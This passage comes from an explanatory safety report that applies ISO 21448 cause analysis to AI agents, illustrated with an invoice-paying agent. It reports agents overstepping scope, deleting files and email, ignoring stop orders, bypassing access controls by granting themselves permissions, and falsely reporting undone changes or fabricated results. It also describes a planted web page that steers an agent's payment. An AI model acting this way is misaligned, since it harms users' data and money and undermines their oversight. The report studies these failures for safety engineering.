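Two experiments work better. The tester first changes the agent and keeps the sentence and the accounts fixed. If another agent asks which suppliers the employee means, the sentence did not force the error, and the original agent has a weakness. The tester then returns to the original agent and changes the sentence. If the agent pays correctly once the request names the four suppliers, it can do the job, and the missing names contributed to the error. If no available agent handles the vague sentence and all of them handle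 the full one, the insufficiency is in the specification. If both changes prevent the error, the tester should record one entry for the agent and one for the sentence.

Agents' choices vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. The agents in the comparison also need some way to avoid the error. If the missing detail is nowhere in the accounts and nobody is available to answer a question, an agent can complete the task correctly only by luck, and its only safe option is to stop.

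### Experiments that remove details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made comparisons of this kind for programming. It took the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with automated tests, and used a language model to shorten each report to a summary without the crucial details. Six models then worked in three settings: with the full report, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus a simulated user. In the third setting, the prompt required the agent to ask questions, and the simulated user, another language model, answered them from the full report.

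Every model did significantly better when it could ask questions than with the summary alone, and significantly better again with the full report. By asking them, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one, and real vague reports usually contain more technical detail than these summaries did. Some models may also have done well on the summaries because of leaked training data.

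In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They made 285 variants by deleting one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. Each model attempted each variant three times and succeeded on it if at least one attempt did. The table shows the results for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to choose and call the right tools.

| Model | Success with the full task | Success with details removed | Success with details removed and a tool for asking | Attempts in which the agent asked |
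|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The fall from 100% to 47% doesn't measure how much vagueness hurts performance in practice, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models could solve and filled half of this set with variants on which agents had failed every time. The rise from 47% to 78% is more informative, because the instruction stayed the same and only the agent's means of asking questions changed. On repair tasks from another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, although its 79% was the best result without questions.

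Pu and colleagues classify a variant by what agents did with it, not by how vague its wording looks. A variant is benign if agents reliably infer the missing detail, and the gap is then not an insufficiency in ISO's sense. It is divergent if some attempts succeed and the outcomes differ, and outcome-critical if all attempts fail. They discard variants that have become a "new task". For example, if somebody deletes the age limits from a request to find all users between 18 and 34, the remaining request is complete and valid, and agents carry it out consistently, but it isn't what the user wanted. Nothing in such a request shows agents that a detail is missing, so the insufficiency can only be one of specification.

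In a separate comparison, Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. Agents often made confident wrong assumptions when given these phrases, whereas deleting a detail may help an agent recognise that something is missing. "The usual suppliers" is also a vague phrase, and so more dangerous than an omission.

### The developer's rule about asking

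Changing "the agent" can mean changing the model or the developer's instructions and software around it. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models either a full report or a summary, left them free to ask questions, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about the right reports 60% of the time when the prompt mentioned questions neutrally, and 84% of the time when it told the model to check first that nothing was missing. With more encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder did not ask under any of the three prompts. In the first experiment, it asked questions only when the researchers added a mandatory step in which it could write nothing else.

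Pu and colleagues found a similar effect with a single note in the prompt. On equally vague tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the note described a user who was waiting to answer, but 124 when it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The agent also recovered less of the lost performance with the second note.

A developer who discourages questions has in effect specified guessing. A rule about when the model should ask for clarification is part of the specification, so its absence can be an insufficiency of specification. This gap is in the developer's text, separate from the gap in the user's instruction, and the developer can close it once for all users. If the rule exists and the model ignores it, the insufficiency is in performance.

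### Destructive actions after vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes closer to hazardous behaviour than a failed code repair, which is usually only a nuisance. Its 69 tasks involve deploying and running software, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. For each task, the researchers wrote one complete instruction and derived 31 variants that differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name the target, and whether the action affects a shared production system. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same.

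Ji and colleagues gave all 2,208 prompts to five combinations of harness and model. The agents acted without asking for confirmation, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run. Ji and colleagues say an agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed.

| Harness and model | Only the correct action | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
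| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In the remaining runs, the agents mostly refused or stopped after an analysis or a plan. They overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's most prominent figure, 55.8% to 67.8%, is higher because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

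Given the same instructions, the agents differ widely. Haiku asked in about four runs out of ten, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. Because DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, it led the table in both correct actions and oversteps. Better instructions prevented more oversteps than any choice among these five agents. When the instruction identified the target exactly, agents acted in 70.9% of runs and were correct in 67.9% of those. With the vaguest targets, described by phrases like "the old one" that matched several objects, they still acted in 59.5% of runs but were correct in only 8.6% of those. Agents therefore overstepped in roughly 23% of all runs with an exact target and 54% with the vaguest. Changing the instruction and changing the agent both helped, so both kinds of insufficiency are present.

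Making it easier for an agent to ask may not stop it from overstepping. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped equally often. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and harmless stops rather than bad guesses. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, since an agent that sees several candidates has something definite to ask. Agents did not ask consistently more often as the intent became vaguer, and danger had almost no effect on whether they acted (65.5% of runs on contained systems, 64.0% on shared or production ones).

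The tool also affects how much damage a vague instruction can do. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 60% of runs on tasks that control live deployments and traffic, and in 77% on tasks that control infrastructure, because a change to these shared settings spreads beyond the named object. On other kinds of task, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs. Ji and colleagues simulated the services that were too large to run in the test. Two of their three models are small versions, so the rates may differ for stronger models.

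### Incidents that users reported

Experiments use vague instructions that researchers made up, whereas *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses evidence from everyday use. The study collected 16,586 problem reports that users filed on GitHub for 13 coding models and assistants, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports to keep, which left 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 of them as safety failures during ordinary, non-malicious use. The annotators then recorded what the user wanted, what the agent did, and how severe the result was, rating 326 incidents as high or critical.

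The largest class is agents breaking an explicit instruction, with 221 incidents (40.4%). Agents destroyed data or code without authorisation in 134 incidents, bypassed access controls in 100, and claimed without evidence to have done something in 86. One incident can belong to several classes. Over 65% of incidents arose during bug fixing or system setup. Agents made unauthorised changes 155 times in each of these two kinds of work. They also made unsupported claims 76 times in bug fixing and carried out destructive deletions 47 times in setup.

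Ambiguity cannot explain the largest class of failures. In one case, a developer told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file, the system would not start, and the agent falsely reported that it had undone the change. An agent that obeyed the instruction would have left the file alone, so this is a performance insufficiency, unless the instruction had dropped out of the context by then. Another case is closer to "the usual suppliers". A developer asked for cloud infrastructure for a development dataset without stating a budget. The agent set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. The request had a gap, but the agent could have looked up the data size and prices and did not.

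The collection contains only confirmed failures, so it gives no failure rate for any kind of task. Bug fixing may account for the most failures because people use these assistants mostly for bug fixing. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this, but elsewhere they conclude that letting agents change a codebase makes failures more likely, which their data cannot establish. Severe and visible failures are also overrepresented in public reports, which often leave out the exact prompt. Without the prompt, nobody can repeat the incident with a clearer instruction or a different agent, so most of these cases are evidence of potential insufficiencies at best.

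### A chain record for "pay the usual suppliers"

Suppose an employee gives the invoice agent this instruction at the end of the month, when six suppliers have open invoices. She means the four with monthly contracts. The agent finds all six among past payments and pays them all, including €4,100 to a caterer whose bill she is disputing. The caterer's invoice looks valid and isn't due for another three weeks, so paying it breaks none of the company's standing instructions.

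| Entry | Record for "pay the usual suppliers" |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Not settled: the employee meant the four contract suppliers, but neither her request nor the company's instructions define "usual" |
| Triggering condition | The request names no supplier, and the six suppliers with open invoices all appear among past payments |
| Element and its insufficiency | Company's instructions; potential insufficiency of specification: no rule for requests that fit more than one group of suppliers. Model; potential performance insufficiency: it picks a group without asking |
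| Output insufficiency | The model orders a payment to the caterer |
| Hazardous behaviour | The company pays €4,100 on a disputed bill |
| Condition under which harm follows | The caterer refuses to return the money |
| Chance for a person to intervene | None beforehand, because the sum is below the clerk's limit and the agent asked nothing; afterwards the employee could see the caterer in a report that lists every payee |

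To decide between the two candidates in the third entry, the company can add a rule that the agent must list the suppliers and wait for approval whenever a request names none, then repeat the same request several times. If the payments to the caterer stop, the missing rule was an insufficiency of specification. If the model sometimes pays anyway, it also has a performance insufficiency, and the company needs a check in the payment tool that does not depend on the model. Naming the four suppliers in the request would probably also have protected the €4,100, but it would not prevent the same error when another employee leaves the names out.

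## Is a malformed tool output a fault or a triggering condition?

The invoice agent relies on what its tools return, so it can pay the wrong amount even when an employee names every supplier correctly. The supplier register may return an error code, a malformed reply, an empty list, a partial list, or another firm's bank details. Under ISO 21448, such a reply could be an output insufficiency, a triggering condition or the result of a fault. The classification depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary and on what the tool's specification requires.

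### Where the boundary runs

Suppose the register returns twenty of the company's thirty suppliers. If the company runs the register and its specification requires the complete list, the register has a bug, and bugs fall under ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448. If the specification allows a shortened reply, the register is working as specified. In that case, if the short list contributes to hazardous behaviour, the register has an insufficiency of specification, and the short list is its output insufficiency.

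But the register may belong to another firm, and the company may be unable to inspect or repair it. The register is then part of the agent's surroundings, like a road sign knocked askew, and the short list is a triggering condition. The weakness that the short list activates must be inside the boundary, such as the model's tendency to treat any list as complete.

ISO's texts support treating a tool either as external to the system or as one of its elements. A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 assigns the causes of hazardous events to standards. It lists the impact of roadside equipment, other vehicles' messages and "external systems" as an external factor, and assigns it to ISO 21448 and several other standards, including ISO 26262. Another company's server therefore stays in the analysis even when it has broken down. However, ISO also mentions automated parking, where the car and the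 car park's equipment may share the work of planning a route and detecting objects. The equipment then performs part of the intended functionality, which is a good reason to treat it as an element. The same is often true of an agent's bought-in tools, since the invoice agent cannot pay anybody without the bank.

ISO notes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, and this matters more for tools than for sensors. A register that cuts every list at twenty entries fits either description, depending on whether its specification says it should return them all. ISO separates the two by their countermeasures, and an analyst can do the same, calling the problem a fault if the remedy is to make the tool meet its specification and an insufficiency if the remedy is to change the specification or make the agent handle short lists.

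A broken part of the system can also trigger a weakness in another part. In a note, ISO allows a scene to include "the presence of failures of parts of the system". On a literal reading, the register's bug could therefore be part of the triggering condition for the model's weakness, even though repairing the bug falls under ISO 26262.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, argues against blaming any single part. It analyzes the whole path from the agent through the wrapper (the code that presents a remote service as a tool) and the service's programming interface to the tool itself. This is sensible advice for finding a cause, but a chain record has to name an element because somebody has to change something. A workable compromise is to place everything the developer can change inside the boundary and everything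 else outside. The record of the printer's double payment already does this, with the bank outside and the payment tool inside.

The classification affects what gets fixed. If a company treats an incomplete list as a bug in its own register, it repairs the register and closes the case without asking why the agent relied on the list. The agent may then fail again when a tool the company cannot repair returns an incomplete list.

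### Errors with and without a message

A loud error shows that something went wrong, for example through an error code, a timeout or text that the harness cannot parse. A silent error looks like a successful result in the agreed format, but its content is misleading, such as an empty list, a truncated one or a plausible wrong number. *RITE* (2026), which tests e-commerce agents, defines a silent error as an incorrect intermediate value and excludes mistakes that come only from the agent's own reasoning or memory. Results that were correct when the agent read them but have since expired are a different problem, as are unexpected screens.

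*Tools Fail* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, was an early study of silent errors in the tools that language models use. It criticised existing methods for assuming that correct inputs guarantee correct outputs and that errors come with a signal. In one of its tests, models used a faulty calculator and often accepted its wrong answers.

Silent errors fit the SOTIF model best because ordinary software cannot easily catch them. When a tool returns an error code, the harness can retry or stop the run by a fixed rule, and a harness that does neither has a bug or lacks a rule. A truncated list contains no error signal for the harness to act on. Every program may be working as specified, and the payment is correct only if the model detects that the list is inconsistent with the rest of its input. Similarly, the camera facing a low sun delivers a valid image that the software then misreads.

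The division is not perfect. The timeouts in Li's simulation were loud, but the agent still could not tell whether the payment had gone through. A permission error is also loud, but an agent can respond to it dangerously, as one of the experiments below shows.

### Plain bugs in agent software

Much of what goes wrong in agent software has nothing to do with triggering conditions. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects for building or running agents. They took a random sample of 385, in proportion to the types of project, and analysed it by hand. They found 34 types of fault and 12 root causes. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, is a data schema mismatch, in which one component produces data in a form that another does not expect. Dependency drift, in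 which an outside library changes and no longer fits the project, accounts for 21.9%. These percentages are shares of 361, the sum of the root-cause counts, not of the 385 sampled.

ISO 21448 would exclude nearly all cases of dependency drift because they are software faults. For example, users could not install the crewAI framework on Windows because it required a library that does not support Windows. An agent that never starts takes no actions, so there is also no hazardous behaviour to explain.

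Schema mismatches have to be classified case by case. In the database project MindsDB, data processing failed because the project's own code mishandled missing values, which is a plain bug. But Shah and colleagues locate schema mismatches where loosely structured text from models and tools meets programs that require a strict format. If an outside service changes the format of its replies, the new format is a condition of the scenario. The developer's program may then meet its specification and still have an insufficiency, because the specification has no rule for replies that don't match the expected format.

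Another 8.0% of the cases are error propagation failures, in which the software loses or garbles an error message between layers. MindsDB, for example, did not report errors that occurred during a deletion. The missing report is a bug, which falls under ISO 26262. A model that receives no error message may conclude that the deletion worked, and that response falls under ISO 21448.

These percentages do not show how often bugs and insufficiencies each occur in agents in use. Shah and colleagues drew on closed reports and accepted code changes, which favours problems that programmers can fix in code. A model that treats a truncated list as complete causes no crash, so the error may never be reported. Of the 385 cases, 234 come from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. One of the 145 developers in the researchers' survey proposed separating outputs with an invalid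 format from outputs that "look correct" but are wrong in substance, which is close to the distinction between loud and silent errors.

### Experiments that inject tool errors

ISO 21448 lists injecting potential triggering conditions among its methods for verifying a car, and researchers now test agents in a similar way. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, including travel booking and share trading. A fifth of the 1,920 trials were undisturbed. In the rest, the test software interfered with one tool call. It raised a timeout, removed a tool, rejected a parameter name, or altered the result of a successful call, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

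Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with an altered value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked normally, so some of the 58.8% may not be genuine detection. A prompt instruction to check every result made no difference for the two models that received it, with detection of altered values going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

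The altered values did little damage to the simulated accounts. Trials with an altered value ended in the same state as an undisturbed run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two undisturbed runs. Kraishan explains that a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report, not the environment. In the causal chain, such a value leads to an output insufficiency, and hazardous behaviour follows only if the agent or a reader of the report acts on it.

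*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with known answers. The agents had a real file system, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell, and each task could be completed in more than one way. The researchers injected nine types of error across 2,100 runs and sorted the results into correct answers, wrong or unsupported answers presented as fact, and honest failures, which include runs without an answer. The table shows results for five of the nine error types, averaged over the agents.

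| Injected error | Correct | Wrong answer presented as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or altered data in a successful reply | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The 38.3% is probably too low because injecting incomplete data changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was done, for instance when the reply had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues call the wrong answers fabrications, which is a harsh word for some of them. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. It had added up the rows correctly, but the tool had returned only half of them.

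A follow-up experiment comes closer to isolating the trigger. Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks, the tool and the point of injection fixed and changed only the reply. Agents presented wrong answers as fact in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit refusal, so the content of the reply affects the failure rate. Every model failed more often with partial data than with a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the rates were 37% and 33%, so an explicit refusal triggered its weakness almost as often as misleading data did.

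Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of error determines how an agent fails more than the model does. Their statistics support that ranking, but both effects are small. The type of error explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication between runs and the model about 4%. Most of the variation comes from the tasks, chance, or particular combinations of model and error.

They also tested a rule in the prompt that told the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. After a permission error, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% with the rule. By the test for vague instructions, the absence of that rule was an insufficiency of specification. With incomplete data, the share went from 38% to 40%, so the rule did not help agents that had not noticed the gap. A separate monitor, which combined a stronger language model with automatic checks, lowered the share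 of wrong answers on incomplete data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts supervising when an error appears, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data.

The remaining insufficiency may not be in the model. If nothing in the reply or elsewhere shows that rows are missing, no agent can notice, however capable. The weakness is then in the tool's specification, which should require the tool to return the number of rows it found along with the rows.

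The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps, but Kaynar and colleagues provide the better evidence on whether it prevents errors, at least for the four agents they tested. When they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all runs. Kraishan found that models that deliberate before answering reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than sibling models that do not. However, Kraishan compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues changed one feature of the same model. Kraishan also judged detection from what the agents wrote after the tool's reply, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

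Loud errors can also be dangerous, because an agent may respond by bypassing a control. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block, DeepSeek-V4 solved 81.9% of the tasks with a permission error, up from 9.7%, because it could now give itself access. The researchers count this as recovery. In a company, though, somebody may have locked the file on purpose, and an agent that unlocked it would be bypassing a control, as some of the coding agents in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection did. Whether the action is intended or hazardous behaviour depends on the specification's rules for locked files.

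Software can catch some silent errors before the model reads them. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a detector that compares tool results with learned expectations, such as which fields a reply should contain. In tests with errors modelled on real production incidents, it caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. It also flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded replies from 427 public tools, including some that contained error codes but were marked as successful. The 0.80% is not a rate of silent errors, because nobody checked all the flags and the detector had a higher flag rate, 1.39%, in artificial workflows that contained no errors.

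### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, records his account. Gupta wanted the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new sub-folder. According to an article in the database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to undo them failed.

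In its closing message, which a reader quoted in the online discussion of Gupta's post *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* (published as anuraag2601), the agent wrote that the first command "likely failed silently". This guess is weak evidence because it came from the same model that had misread the situation. The attribution depends on what reached the model. If the shell produced an error message and the harness dropped it, the harness had a bug, much like the error propagation failures in Shah and colleagues' sample. If the message reached the model, the model ignored it, which is a performance insufficiency. If there was no message, the silent failure is a triggering condition. Gupta published a log of the session, which an analyst could use to choose between these explanations.

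The later commands are a clearer example of a SOTIF problem. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can instead rename the file to the missing folder's name. Each new file would then replace the previous one, which fits the report that only one survived. If that is what happened, the move commands worked as specified and correctly reported success. The agent also wrote that it had believed the moves succeeded. Listing the new folder's contents after the first move would have revealed the mistake with at most one file lost. If the agent's instructions did not require a check before continuing, that would be an insufficiency of specification, whatever the shell reported.

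### Hostile tool outputs

An attacker can produce the same chain on purpose. Suppose the agent searches the web for a supplier's new bank details and finds a page that somebody has planted with a false account number. The page is a condition of the scenario, the model's trust in search results is the weakness, and the payment to the thief is the hazardous behaviour. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* also notes that an adversary in one tool can affect the others, just as a bug can. The standard's exclusion of attacks still makes sense, because a test with accidental errors can't estimate how often an attack would succeed. Such a test can estimate how often the agent accepts a wrong account number, but an attacker looks for the version of the page that works. Some countermeasures, such as paying only to accounts in the company's register, work against both errors and attacks, so a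 company should share one list of insufficiencies between its safety and security analyses.

### A chain record for a truncated list

Suppose a company's agent pays a wholesaler's monthly bill after deducting credit notes for returned goods. This month, the bill is €4,900 and there are 23 credit notes, worth €2,150 in total. The agent requests them from an online accounting service, which sends at most 20 entries per reply and does not mention that there are more. The 20 credit notes it sends are worth €1,500, so the agent pays €3,400 instead of €2,750. Whether the company records the incomplete reply as a fault or a triggering condition depends on whether it treats the service as an element of the system or as part of the system's surroundings.

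| Entry | Service outside the boundary | Service inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Pay €2,750 | Pay €2,750 |
| Triggering condition | A successful reply contains 20 of the 23 credit notes, with no sign that any are missing | The wholesaler has issued more than 20 credit notes in a month |
| Element and its insufficiency | Harness; potential insufficiency of specification: no rule to request further entries. Model; potential performance insufficiency: it treats the list as complete | Accounting service; potential insufficiency of specification: its replies give no total and no sign that entries are missing |
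| Output insufficiency | The model orders a payment of €3,400 | The service returns 20 credit notes as if they were all |
| Hazardous behaviour | The company pays €650 too much | The company pays €650 too much |
| Condition under which harm follows | The wholesaler goes bankrupt before refunding the money | The wholesaler goes bankrupt before refunding the money |
| Chance for a person to intervene | None beforehand, because the sum is below the clerk's limit; afterwards the clerk could compare the payment with the wholesaler's next statement | The same |

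If the service's documentation promises all entries in one reply, the right-hand column no longer applies, because the service has a bug that its provider has to fix. The left-hand column still applies, and the company can test it without the provider's help by having the harness fetch the remaining entries and repeating the run. If the agent then pays €2,750, the missing rule contributed to the error. To examine the model, the company can restore the short list and add the line "20 of 23 entries". A model that still pays €3,400 has a performance insufficiency, because the reply now shows that three credit notes are missing.

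## Where does the chain begin when an agent's context is out of date?

The accounting service's list of credit notes was already incomplete when it reached the agent. An agent's context can also become wrong later, even when every tool works correctly. The world may change after the agent has read about it. The harness may lose a detail when it shortens a long context. Or the agent may make a mistake, write it down, and later treat its own note as fact.

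### When the world changes after the agent has read it

Suppose the invoice agent prepares a €7,000 payment to the printer at nine, using the bank details in the supplier register. The sum is above the clerk's limit, so the agent waits for approval. At ten, a colleague enters the printer's new bank account in the register. At eleven, the clerk approves the payment, and the agent sends it to the old account because the old details are still in its context and no rule requires it to read the register again.

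An outdated map causes the same kind of error in a car. Suppose roadworks shift the lanes of a motorway after the last map update. The triggering condition is a stretch where the road and the map disagree. The insufficiency may be one of performance, if the car follows the map although its cameras show the new markings, or one of specification, if nobody set a limit on the map's age. For the invoice agent, the triggering condition is the change in the register between reading and payment, and the insufficiency is the lack of a rule to read the register again before paying. Both triggers come from outside the system, so a tester can edit the map or the register and repeat the test with any version of the software.

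Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and chat accounts. They labelled 56 of the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls as vulnerable, because a later call relies on data from an earlier call still being current. An error could occur in these tasks, but the count doesn't measure how often one does.

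Lilienthal and Hong then tried three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools flagged only 14% of the vulnerable plans. Merging the check and the action into one tool worked better, and in the chat environment it cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Lilienthal and Hong report that all three measures together reduced vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The 12% probably counts only the plans the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, or 12% of the 66 tasks. If so, it leaves out most of the vulnerable plans.

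The invoice agent's gap is two hours long because a clerk has to approve the payment. A payment tool that reads the register at the moment of payment would close the gap, but if the account details had changed, the money would go to an account the clerk never saw. In that case, the tool should ask her to approve the payment again. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers have found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

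### Memories that have expired

The gap can last for months when an agent keeps notes from one run to the next. Memory tools often store notes as text and return the ones most similar to the current question. *StaleBench* (2026) shows that this doesn't favour the newer of two conflicting notes, because both name the same person or company and so match the question about equally well. On real facts that had changed over time, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The weakness is in the memory tool, which is specified to rank notes by similarity and ignore their dates.

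An agent can retrieve the right note and still fail to act on it. In the small experiments of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes contained the latest value in 55 attempts at the hardest tasks, and the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a related error, where an agent books the user's "usual airline" from memory although its current context shows that the user has switched. In these cases the insufficiency is in the model, because its context contained the correct information.

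*STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios with 1,200 questions and found that models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the new fact. So if an analyst asks the model after a failure whether its memory was out of date, and it answers correctly, the model may still have been the weak element.

One outdated note can also make others wrong. *PACMI* (2026) built 100 test cases in which one memory supports a second and a later decision relies on the second. Suppose the invoice agent noted that the printer's bank is in the same country, concluded from this that payments arrive within a day, and decided to pay the printer on the due date. If the printer switches to a foreign bank and somebody corrects only the first note, the agent will still pay on the due date and the money will arrive late. The trigger is still the printer's change of bank, but the error reaches the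 payment through the agent's own conclusions.

### Rules that compaction removes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness typically has a model summarise the work so far, discards the full history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary is meant to keep the task going, so it concentrates on the goal, the progress and the next steps. An instruction such as "don't pay the caterer until I tell you" is none of these, and it may be hundreds of steps old. If the summary omits it, the agent sees an ordinary unpaid invoice and pays it.

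*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with sessions that began with a company rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models each went through nine such tasks three times, and a program checked their tool calls. As long as the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After the context was compacted once into a summary, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit. They rose by 6 points for general norms such as protecting secret keys, because models often follow these without being told. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the rates may be lower with longer ones.

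Chen tested whether the missing rule was the cause by giving GLM-5.1 a summary without it. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs, but never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so a context of that length was not the cause. In another test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

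| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the model writing the summary drives the failure, not the model acting on it. The summary writer does matter, since GLM's summaries were the safest for all three models. But the acting model also contributes, so the second half of the conclusion is too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

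Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted 15 instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions, and found that the compacted versions kept only 17% of them on average. One reason may be that summaries hardly grow with the text they replace. In the tool-use sessions, summaries by gpt-oss-120b, an open model, grew from 533 to 631 tokens while the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000. With the longer history, this model kept 80% of the instructions given at the end, 57% of those in the middle and only 36% of those at the start, where people usually give standing instructions.

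A test that scores only the finished task can miss the loss of instructions when an agent's context is compacted. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild two existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores differed little whether the harness compacted early or late. The agents' work was in files they could read again, but the rules existed only in the context. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

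The remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary. When Chen's harness stored each rule separately and reinserted it word for word after every compaction, violations fell to zero for all seven models. This took about 47 tokens. By the test used for vague instructions, a harness that doesn't do this has an insufficiency of specification.

### The mailbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, had started deleting her email. Willison (2026) quotes her account on his weblog. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it set off compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent lost the instruction. A screenshot shows her ordering it to stop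 three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it continued running commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on Yue's own account for the claim that the instruction was lost, and nobody appears to have published the compaction summary. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said that she might have missed something. If compaction happened only once, before she ordered the agent to stop, it also can't explain why the agent carried on. Either the harness did not pass her messages to the model while it was working, or the model received them and continued.

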